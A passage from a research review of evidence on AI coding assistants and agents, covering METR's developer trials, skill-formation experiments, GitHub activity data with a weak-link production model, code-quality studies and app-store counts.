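At Microsoft, Copilot raised the output of developers with below-median tenure by 27 to 39 percent, depending on the measure, compared with 8 to 13 percent for longer-serving colleagues. The newer developers were also more likely to adopt Copilot and to keep using it. The gap in output gains appears in every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant. If the gap is real, Copilot made new recruits more useful relative to veterans, so these gains alone do not easily explain the later fall in junior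 hiring.

Pull requests are also an imperfect unit, because AI can lead developers to split the same work into smaller pieces, which would raise the count. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request is fairly stable within a company because of its habits and rules. Their evidence on quality is mixed. After developers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat larger share of pull requests, while at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded, meaning the code compiled into a working program, fell by 17 percent.

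### Experienced developers on familiar code

An experiment by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave the opposite result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

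Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task then had a 50% chance of being assigned to allow AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens and reported their own hours, including time spent on reviewers' corrections. Because the developers chose the tasks before the random assignment, AI could not improve the measured result by producing longer code or more pull requests.

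Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. The 34 economists predicted a 39 percent reduction, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

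Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size of those projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge. They caution that the sample is too small to establish any single cause.

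Willison thought instead that AI tools take much longer to learn than most people expect. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and the one developer with over 50 hours' experience of it did work faster with AI. Nate Rush, who co-ran the trial, replied that earlier studies had found gains among people with no more practice. Rush added that heavy AI users may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if it had not improved. One fast developer is weak evidence for a learning curve, but Rush accepted that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn.

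Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture in their research review, *Vibe Coding*, that AI speeds up work on new code and that the gain shrinks or reverses on mature code. That fits the results from the toy server and METR's old projects. It fits the company experiments less well, since much of the work at a firm like Microsoft is presumably on existing products. None of the studies in the review was designed to compare the two kinds of code.

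### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. The returning developers took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

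METR (2026) warned that the figures were probably a bad guide to the real effect. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

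When developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up, AI looks less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them and does nothing for the rest. AI then saves 25 percent of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment covers only six tasks and the measured saving is 8 percent. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the gain for these developers. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made developers more selective.

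Some of this had already happened in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they didn't want to risk a "no AI" result on important or daunting tasks. So the 19 percent slowdown may also be an overestimate, though nobody knows by how much. A few months later, the same participant found a slowdown much harder to believe because the models had improved so quickly.

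Agents caused two further problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Some also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the trial lost the cases in which AI would have saved the most time.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to set tasks like the one Peng and colleagues used. Another option is to have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but even more people might then refuse to take part, and paying developers to work without AI costs more as the tools improve.

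Evidence on current agents is thinner than the number of studies suggests. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the economic literature on AI's productivity effects had tested only autocomplete and chat tools. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that the existing field experiments compare having AI with not having it, so they can't show what a better model adds. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents to its developers in early 2026, but Microsoft did not assign them at random.

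### Whether AI help slows learning

Two randomised studies from 2026 tested what developers understand after working with AI, which is relevant to the concern that too few beginners will become experienced engineers.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python programming library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write full solutions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the developers working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

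Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
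| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so people who were keener to learn may have asked better questions. The table therefore can't establish that asking for explanations protects learning, but it is a reason to run an experiment that assigns the approaches at random.

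In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their files directly, and the others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group finished faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted work as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, so you could no longer tell from the finished game who understood it.

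The students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Former agent users did slightly better because they started from more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that head start, the agent users did worse, but the adjustment is unreliable because the agent had produced the head start. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, which was already an old model.

Both studies questioned people within minutes of the task. Neither shows whether developers who use agents for a year become worse engineers, or whether the missing knowledge still matters if agents also do the debugging. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same pattern in learning experiments more widely. People do better work while using AI, but their unaided skill afterwards is flat or weaker. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because no study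 measures learning across a whole workforce.

### Why developers misjudge their own speed

To know how much time AI saved, a developer would have to know how long the same task would have taken without it, and nobody can do a task for the first time both ways. The developers in METR's first trial predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer than others, but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

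Developers may overestimate how much time AI saves them partly because working with it takes less effort. Some of METR's participants found work with AI less tiring, and an hour of watching and waiting may feel shorter than an hour of typing. Expectations probably matter too. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, Copilot users estimated on average that it had made them 35 percent more productive, and the control group, who had only seen a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average. Using the tool seems to have added little to people's first impression of it. In this case the estimate was too low, so self-reports do not always overstate the gain.

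Surveys have the same weakness. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

AI can make developers faster without making their work more valuable, because it changes which tasks they choose. Suppose a developer spends seven hours of an eight-hour day on the usual work without AI, then spends the last hour having an agent build a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. The day's output would have taken 17 hours without AI, so the developer looks more than twice as fast. But if the dashboard is worth no more than the hour of usual work it replaced, the employer has gained nothing.

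There are several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. METR used a convenience sample, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between developers' beliefs and measured results, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents' median retrospective estimate for March 2025 was a 1.3-fold gain in value, although METR's trial was measuring a slowdown at that time. The two groups differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

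Estimates from logs of agents' work don't rely on developers' memory, but they still depend on which tasks developers give to agents. METR had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these as a soft upper bound, partly because people give agents the tasks that agents do well. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half gets at most 2.5 times as much done. The person with the largest savings usually ran more than two agents at once. METR's trials would mostly not capture this way of working because participants do one task at a time.

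### From a faster task to more software

A good experiment shows whether a tool caused a change in the work it measured. It is much less informative about the value of engineers' work, which depends on decisions outside the experiment. The developer already has the task when timing begins, so the experiment doesn't show whether cheaper code leads a company to take on a project it would otherwise have skipped, or to spend the time on low-value work such as extra dashboards.

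Experiments also leave out some of the time spent on review. METR counted the time its developers spent responding to reviewers, but not the reviewers' own time. In a company experiment, colleagues without AI may have to review the extra pull requests from developers with it, which leaves them less time for their own code. That would widen the gap between the two groups and exaggerate the gain from AI. Once everyone had the tool, that part of the gain would disappear, and everyone would have more code to review. Microsoft assigned many developers by team, which limits this problem as long as people mostly review their teammates' work.

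A merged pull request may wait months for a release, and buyers may not want what is in it. If the 26 percent gain from Copilot carried through fully to finished software, and developers were the whole cost of making it, developer employment would fall by about 11 percent with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 and rise by about 12 percent with an elasticity of 1.5. If half the gain were lost between the pull request and the release, the fall and the rise would each be about 6 percent.

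## Records of developer activity: how much extra code becomes released software

Most of the experiments end at a finished task or a pull request, so they don't measure how much of the extra work reaches anyone outside the team. GitHub's records cover work from single lines of code to releases. Demirer and colleagues used them to follow more than 100,000 developers before and after they adopted an AI coding tool. The researchers estimate that the tools together raised commits by about 180 percent but releases by only about 30 percent.

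The gap greatly changes the estimated effect on jobs. Assuming again that developers are the whole cost of software, if each one finishes 180 percent more of it, employment falls by 40 percent with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 and rises by 67 percent with an elasticity of 1.5. If each finishes 30 percent more, employment falls by 12 percent or rises by 14 percent with the same elasticities.

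### Comparing adopters with developers a year earlier

The researchers first determined when each developer began using a tool. For GitHub Copilot they had Microsoft's confidential subscription and usage data, and for other tools they looked for traces in public projects. Claude Code reads a configuration file called CLAUDE.md, so they used the date of a developer's first commit to such a file as the adoption date. OpenAI's Codex puts its name on the branches it creates, and GitHub's agent opens pull requests from a bot account. The autocomplete group adopted Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete, and the agent groups adopted their tools in 2025.

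Demirer and colleagues then paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools, had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits over the preceding eleven weeks. For the tools they identified from Microsoft's data, they matched by week instead. They used the partner's activity from the earlier year because a partner from the same year might be using AI privately, which would hide part of the effect. For each adopter, they calculated the change in weekly output from its earlier average and subtracted the partner's change.

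Commits by developers who adopted agents rose 259 percent in the first week. People often adopt a tool as they start something new, and they experiment with it at first, so the main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

The design cannot separate the tool's effect from anything else that changed for active developers between 2024 and 2025. Adopters and partners followed parallel paths in the eleven weeks before adoption, but they were matched on commits alone and wrote very different amounts of code. Before adoption, the median Claude Code adopter changed 1,618 lines a week, compared with 468 for the median partner.

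### The results by stage

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents used alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +12% |

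With every AI tool, lines of code increase far more than releases do. The 180 percent gain in commits and the 30 percent gain in releases are sums across the AI columns, which describe different people in different years. The 30 percent adds the 10 percent gain for people who took up Copilot in 2022 to the 20 percent gain for people who took up agents in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the 30 percent with an eightfold increase in lines of code, but that increase is for agents used alongside the developer, where releases rose 20 percent.

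Agents working alone break the pattern at one stage. They increase pull requests by more than they increase commits, because they open pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues give no release figure for these agents because they can't publish releases, and because a release belongs to a whole project and can't be divided between the agent's work and the developer's.

Releases rose by 20 percent on average, but the increase varied widely by tool. They rose by 29 percent among adopters of Claude Code and by 38 percent among adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, but barely at all among adopters of Codex or of Copilot's agent for the code editor. The tools may differ in quality, or they may attract different people. Claude Code runs from a command line, which probably draws more expert users.

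Better models seem to increase commits more than practice with the tools does. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the tool's effect on commits declined and levelled off through mid-2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Early Copilot users, whose model did not change during the study, show no such rise. The data end in early 2026, so they don't show the effect of later models.

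Demirer and colleagues note that their estimate for autocomplete, a 36 percent gain in commits, fits the results of randomised experiments at three companies. But those experiments counted pull requests, which rose by 26 percent, compared with 11 percent in the GitHub data. The experiments were imprecise enough that the two pull request figures could be consistent.

### Surges of activity, averages and what counts as a release

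To test whether they were mistaking busy periods for an effect of AI, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two products that don't write code: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. They detected Docker adoption from a configuration file, as they did for Claude Code. Commits surged after people adopted either product. The increase then faded to an effect that could be zero for GitHub Pro and settled at 23 percent for Docker. They regard the Docker estimate as an upper limit on the bias, since Docker itself probably makes developers somewhat more productive.

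By that standard, agents clearly do increase commits, because 109 percent is far more than 23. The evidence on releases is much weaker. Docker adopters' releases rose by 12 percent, more than autocomplete users' did, and Docker adopters also had larger increases in files and pull requests. Subtracting Docker's 12 percent from the 20 percent for agents leaves 8 points, with a standard error of about 5, so the remaining difference could be due to chance.

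The averages also give equal weight to each developer's percentage change, however little that person had been doing. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55 percent, but their total output rises by only about 11 percent. For each measure, the researchers rank developers by their earlier activity and report the effect of agents separately for each tenth. In the most active tenth, commits rose by 12 percent and pull requests by 9 percent, while lines of code and releases did not rise. In the least active tenth, lines of code rose more than a hundredfold.

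Full-time professionals may be common in the top tenth, which would make these figures discouraging for anyone who expects agents to multiply professional output. But the ranking covers only public work, so an engineer whose employer keeps its code private can look like an occasional contributor.

The release count also has problems. For each week, the researchers take the projects a developer committed to over the previous twelve weeks and count how many published at least one release. A developer who makes small contributions to more projects therefore gets a higher count. A team that keeps to monthly releases shows no gain even if each release contains more, so the count can miss much of the growth in finished software.

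The release estimates also leave out everyone whose projects had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change needs a starting figure above zero. That leaves about 14,000 of the 121,000 cases in which a developer adopted an agent, and it excludes anyone who published a first program because of one. For both reasons, the true gain in finished software could be larger than 20 percent. The same researchers found that the number of new apps in the app stores rose, but total use of them did not.

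Finally, the study covers only public projects. Internal GitHub data from November 2025 show that its method detects 24 percent of the people using autonomous agents, because the others use them only on private code. It captures 73 percent of the use by the people it detects. The link between code and releases may be different at companies that write software for themselves. It would be weaker if they review changes more strictly than hobby projects do, and stronger if they have a long list of approved requests waiting for a developer.

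### Why gains fade: the weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the fading with a weak-link argument. If every stage of production is necessary, the stage that improves least limits total output. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. For example, someone has to make sure that lines of code work together before they become a file, and decide that commits are complete before they become a pull request.

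Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put the same effort as before into the next. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The output elasticity, θ, is the percentage rise in a stage's output when it receives 1 percent more from the stage below. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the extra material can replace human effort. If σ is above one, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce reviewing. If it is below one, output depends on having enough of both.

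The researchers chose the two values that best reproduce the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines and any gain further up must have come from below. They assumed that both values are the same at every stage. The best fit is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and the formula

[0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent, so A is 3.28 and A⁻³ is 0.028. Multiplying that by 0.75 and adding 0.25 gives 0.271. Raising 0.271 to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, or 54 percent more files. Using 1.54 as the new A gives the gain in commits, and the same calculation is repeated for each stage up to releases.

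| Stage | Observed with autocomplete | Formula, 228% more lines | Formula, unlimited lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% |

The last column is a calculation from their formula, not a result they publish. As A grows without limit, A^(−3) falls to zero, leaving only the 0.25 in the brackets. Files can then rise by at most 59 percent and, after four more stages, releases by at most about 9.5 percent. Autocomplete, at 228 percent, already raises releases by 9.1 percent. With these values, writing code even faster would add almost nothing to releases, provided that every other stage stays human and people put no more effort into it.

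By the same formula, 1 percent more code would have raised releases by 0.24 percent before AI, and 1 percent more human effort at all the later stages would have raised them by 0.76 percent. After the gain from autocomplete, the figures are 0.01 and 0.99 percent. Further code would then be worth almost nothing, while an hour spent checking, combining and releasing it would be worth more than before. This is consistent with Gans and Goldfarb's argument that automating some of a job's interdependent tasks can make the worker more valuable, but it doesn't show how many such workers companies will want.

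A tool's effect on releases also depends on the stage at which it helps. By the formula, doubling the lines of code raises releases by 8 percent, but doubling pull requests raises them by 25 percent, because fewer human stages remain. Demirer and colleagues used the formula to test whether agents do more than write lines. If agents used alongside the developer only wrote lines, the formula implies they would raise files by 58 percent, commits by 32 percent and pull requests by 20 percent. The observed gains were about three times as large at each of these stages, so agents evidently help with the later work as well.

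### How much the model can bear

The ceiling of 9.5 percent assumes that developers do nothing with the time they save, but someone who no longer writes code can review and release more. If writing code took 9 percent of the week, the low end of the survey range, and developers spread that time evenly over the later stages, they would put 10 percent more effort into those stages, and the ceiling on the increase in releases would rise to about 20 percent. If writing code took 61 percent of the week, releases could nearly triple. The formula's two values come from a tool that probably saved much less time than agents now do, so they are weak evidence of what happens when developers reorganise their whole week.

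The estimate of σ also depends heavily on one step, the drop from a 228 percent rise in lines to a 51 percent rise in files. The formula can reproduce such a steep first drop, followed by gentler ones, only if σ is low. Lines are the least reliable of the six counts. Before adoption, autocomplete users changed an average of about 42,000 lines a week, while the median user changed about 2,200, so a few enormous commits dominate the average.

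The result changes if the calculation leaves out lines of code and starts from the 51 percent gain in files. With σ = 0.25, the predicted gains at the four remaining stages are 29, 18, 13 and 9 percent. With σ = 1 and θ = 0.65, they are 31, 19, 12 and 8 percent. The observed gains were 36, 11, 14 and 10 percent, so the two versions fit about equally well, but they imply different limits on releases. If developers produced ten times as many files, releases would rise by 51 percent with σ = 1, and there would be no ceiling on further growth. With σ = 0.25, releases could never rise by more than 14 percent. This calculation, based on figures published by Demirer and colleagues, supports their description of the production function as highly stylised and the exercise as suggestive.

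Lines of code rose 183 percent after people adopted Docker. From that rise, the formula gives increases of 52, 29, 19, 13 and 9 percent for the later stages, while the observed increases were 68, 23, 22, 4 and 12 percent. The fit is looser than for autocomplete, but the increases again tend to shrink at later stages. Some of the shrinking may therefore come from how the counts behave whenever a developer gets busier, with or without AI.

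AI agents tend to write more lines than a person would for the same feature, which could also exaggerate how much the gains fade. Demirer and colleagues reply that this wordiness can't inflate the number of commits, pull requests or releases, and that the gains fade even with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Developers also don't seem to have split their work into smaller commits, since the average number of lines per commit did not fall after adoption. These replies address the problem for the comparison of commits with releases, but not for the estimate of σ, which depends on the line count.

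The broad finding still holds despite all this, because agents increased commits and pull requests several times as much as they increased releases. The claim that the stages done by people put a hard limit on the gain is much less certain.

### Code quality and the work of reviewing

If checking limits how much code gets released, the quality of agents' code matters because it determines how much checking people have to do. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, 2026) collected about 112,000 public pull requests from June to August 2025. Five agents produced some 91,000 and people the rest. The median pull request changed about 60 lines for people and 376 for Claude Code. Codex was an exception, with changes no larger than people's.

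Popescu and colleagues also followed merged code for three weeks and found that later commits reworked agents' code more than people's. Heavy reworking can mean that the code was poor, or just that the project was new and changing fast. Agents' pull requests came from tiny projects more often than people's did. About 75 percent of Codex's pull requests were in projects with no stars (GitHub users star projects they like), compared with 41 percent of people's.

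The study also shows that a pull request may get very little review. Half of the merged Codex pull requests were merged within half a minute. The developers may have checked the code in Codex's own window beforehand, as Popescu and colleagues suggest, or not at all. The median for people's pull requests was 24 minutes, rising to about ten hours in the more popular projects. Counting all merged pull requests equally, however little review they received, will overstate how much finished work agents have added.

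In established projects, agents' code looks better. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 489 Python projects with more than 100 stars each. Maintainers merged 77 percent of the agents' 9,428 pull requests. The rate ranged from 90 percent for Codex to 38 percent for Devin, made by Cognition. The paper also compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences could be due to chance.

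That is good news about the code that reaches users, but it doesn't show that people could stop checking the agents' work. Maintainers had rejected almost a quarter of that work before the comparison began. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, on which anyone would make fewer mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite less favourable figures from SWE-chat, a collection of agent sessions that open-source developers volunteered to log. Only 44 percent of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' commits. Commits from vibe coding introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of commits by people alone. Developers asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that volunteers who log their sessions may be unusual, but the low survival rate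 suggests another reason why lines of code overstate progress.

Complexity matters because it makes later changes slower. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by He and others, *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, which found that adopting the AI code editor Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term and made their code more complex in the long term. If that holds widely, slower development later will offset some of today's extra output. The added complexity would also create work for engineers, though users would rather not pay for it.

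The burden on reviewers does seem to have grown. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) tracked 11,097 GitHub projects from January 2023 to May 2026 and used their different adoption dates to estimate the effect of agents. Adopting agents made review about 5 percent deeper and did not significantly change the number of human contributors.

But newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points as soon as agents arrived, and stayed lower. Zhang and colleagues call the overall pattern dilution, because agents' contributions accumulate while the number of people stays stable. Open source is one of the places where beginners have traditionally gained experience and a public record of their work, but its contributors are often volunteers, so this isn't evidence about hiring.

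### Whether the human stages will last

The weak-link argument holds for engineers only while some stages of the work need them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that need will last. They describe software work as a sandwich, with executing between deciding and delivering, and argue that the outer layers resist automation for reasons that better models won't remove. AI has already taken over most of the middle, so they expect that even instant and perfect execution would change little.

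Their case for the deciding layer starts with specifying what a program should do, which depends on users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. They accept that AI will take over more of these decisions. But they argue that once any company can hand a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives an advantage, so companies compete on harder decisions that people still make. They expect this process to continue without end because software keeps getting more complex.

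The computer scientist Fred Brooks made a similar point forty years ago in *No Silver Bullet*, arguing that better tools can remove the difficulties that come from clumsy technology, but not the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about delivery on responsibility, since someone has to answer for a system that loses customers' money. They say AI is still too unreliable for a company to release critical code that nobody understands. Even if AI becomes reliable, society could choose to keep people responsible by law. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. Supervising agents already takes a lot of effort, and they cite Willison's report of being mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

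Practitioners make related arguments from experience. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that writing code is a by-product of working out what you want, and that people can't hand this understanding over to AI or take ownership of a program without it. But Ewerlöf accepts that you don't need to read the code of prototypes or software for your own use, and expects the price of most software to collapse. Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, has the impression that the gap between good and poor engineers has never been bigger, which is what you would expect if the work left to humans were the hard part.

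The GitHub study supports Narayanan and Kapoor less firmly than they suggest. It shows that releases grew much less than code, but not why. People may have been slow to decide or review, or the projects may have had no reason to publish more often. Demirer and colleagues also draw a different lesson about the future, expecting the gap between code and releases to narrow if tools take over more of the later stages. Autocomplete helped only with writing lines of code, but agents now open pull requests, so the bottleneck is moving to later stages.

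Under their formula, releases could rise by at most 9.5 percent if AI supplied unlimited code and people did everything else. The limit would be 32 percent if AI supplied unlimited finished pull requests, and 59 percent if people did only the last step, the release itself. If AI could do that too, there would be no limit. The exact numbers deserve little trust, for the reasons above, but the pattern matters for engineers because the remaining work becomes more valuable with each stage AI takes over, until AI takes the last one and the work is no longer scarce. This matches Imas's warning that a job can lose its value suddenly after years of gains.

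Legal responsibility may not prevent this, because it requires somebody to answer for the result but doesn't determine how many people are needed. One engineer might sign off on work that used to occupy ten. The comparison with cranes supports both sides, since a crane needs an operator but replaces many people who carried loads by hand. Whether there would be enough work for everyone depends on the demand for software, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on that demand growing.

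Forecasters disagree about how soon AI could do the remaining stages. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. If so, AI could soon decide what to build and check the result as well as any engineer, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case would depend only on law and choice. Patel changed position partly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. But a computer can check a proof, while no automatic test shows whether a hospital's booking system suits its users.

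In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but he also saw about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Even if full automation arrived in 2040, someone who started work as an engineer at 22 in 2026 would be 36.

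## Market data: how much more software is published, used and bought

AI tools have led individual developers to write far more code and release somewhat more software, so industry totals should be rising too. They are rising very fast on GitHub and more slowly in the app stores. But demand for developers depends on whether people want the extra software, and software use and purchases have changed much less than production.

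### Activity on GitHub

Developers and their agents made 34.3 billion commits on GitHub in the year to September 30, 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. They merged 1.3 billion pull requests, up from 402 million two years earlier. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) takes these figures from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on its own platform. Code uploads, which GitHub calls pushes, outnumbered those of 2024 and 2025 combined, according to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026).

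Most of the growth is recent. In April 2026 GitHub reported a record month of 1.4 billion commits. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that the monthly count had reached 7.38 billion by September. If GitHub counted both months the same way, commits grew about fivefold in roughly five months. GitHub says the acceleration began around June and mentions better models and wider use of agents, but doesn't single out a cause.

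Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of September's pull requests, up from 17 percent in March. The number of these pull requests rose about sixfold, to 110 million. The figures imply that pull requests without a detected agent also rose over the same period, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of those were probably agents' work too, because GitHub can only detect agents that leave a trace and describes its share as a minimum. Agents' pull requests changed several files in 87 percent of cases, compared with 79 percent for the others, which gives reviewers more to check.

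The Octoverse totals generally include private projects, so they cover much more than the public records behind the developer-level estimates. But they measure activity, and an AI agent can easily commit its work after every small step. In September, there were six times as many commits as a year earlier but only four times as many merged pull requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* (2026).

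New projects, or repositories, have grown more slowly still. Demirer and colleagues counted merged pull requests and new projects on public GitHub from 2019 to early 2026. Both grew roughly linearly until the end of 2024 and then accelerated, merged pull requests more sharply than new projects. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) found in *The Customer Is the Builder* that developers created 67 percent more public projects than in the preceding twelve months. That figure overstates the growth in usable programs, since many projects are empty or abandoned.

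Malo and colleagues found 16.46 million public GitHub commits in September 2026 that named an AI tool as author or co-author, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounts for 87 percent of them, partly because it adds a credit line to its commits. Developers can remove the line, and many tools never add one. Copies of the same project can inflate the count. The credited commits equal only about 0.2 percent of GitHub's total for the month (which includes private projects), so they are a better guide to growth than to scale.

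The growth is also uneven. RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* examined 15 widely used open-source projects, many of them written in the older language C. Fewer than 1 percent of their roughly 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026 carried an AI marker, and most of the marked commits came from two projects. The true share may be higher, because contributors may have submitted AI-written code under their own names. Still, the low share fits the finding that agents raise the output of the most active developers least. Much of the new activity is probably in new or private projects rather than in the established programs that others depend on.

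### New packages and new apps

Publishing software takes more effort than committing code, so counts of published software should be closer to what users get. Malo and colleagues measured growth in new packages, which are bundles of reusable code that developers install from public registries. On PyPI, the main registry for the Python language, growth averaged 26 percent a year before ChatGPT, 1 percent between ChatGPT's release and February 2025, and 23 percent after that, when coding agents arrived. On crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, the rates for the same periods were 39, 19 and 123 percent.

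Agents coincided with only a return to the old growth rate on PyPI, but with a boom in Rust packages. Growth still accelerated in both registries after Malo and colleagues tried to remove throwaway packages, for example by counting a PyPI project only if its developer published a second version within 90 days. Changes in registry rules, spam or the number of developers could explain part of the acceleration, and its best-fitting start date differs by registry.

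Of these counts, the one for apps is closest to ordinary consumers. Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs in four marketplaces. For three of the marketplaces, they also tracked how much people used each month's new programs in their first three months.

| | Apple App Store | Google Play | Chrome Web Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| New programs a month, earlier | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 5,000 (2023) |
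| New programs a month, latest | about 100,000 (April 2026) | about 60,000 (mid-2026) | about 13,000 (mid-2026) |
| Total use in first three months | flat | flat | falling, as it was before agents |
| Share with almost no audience | rose from 79% to 86% | rose slightly | rose from 18% to 31% |

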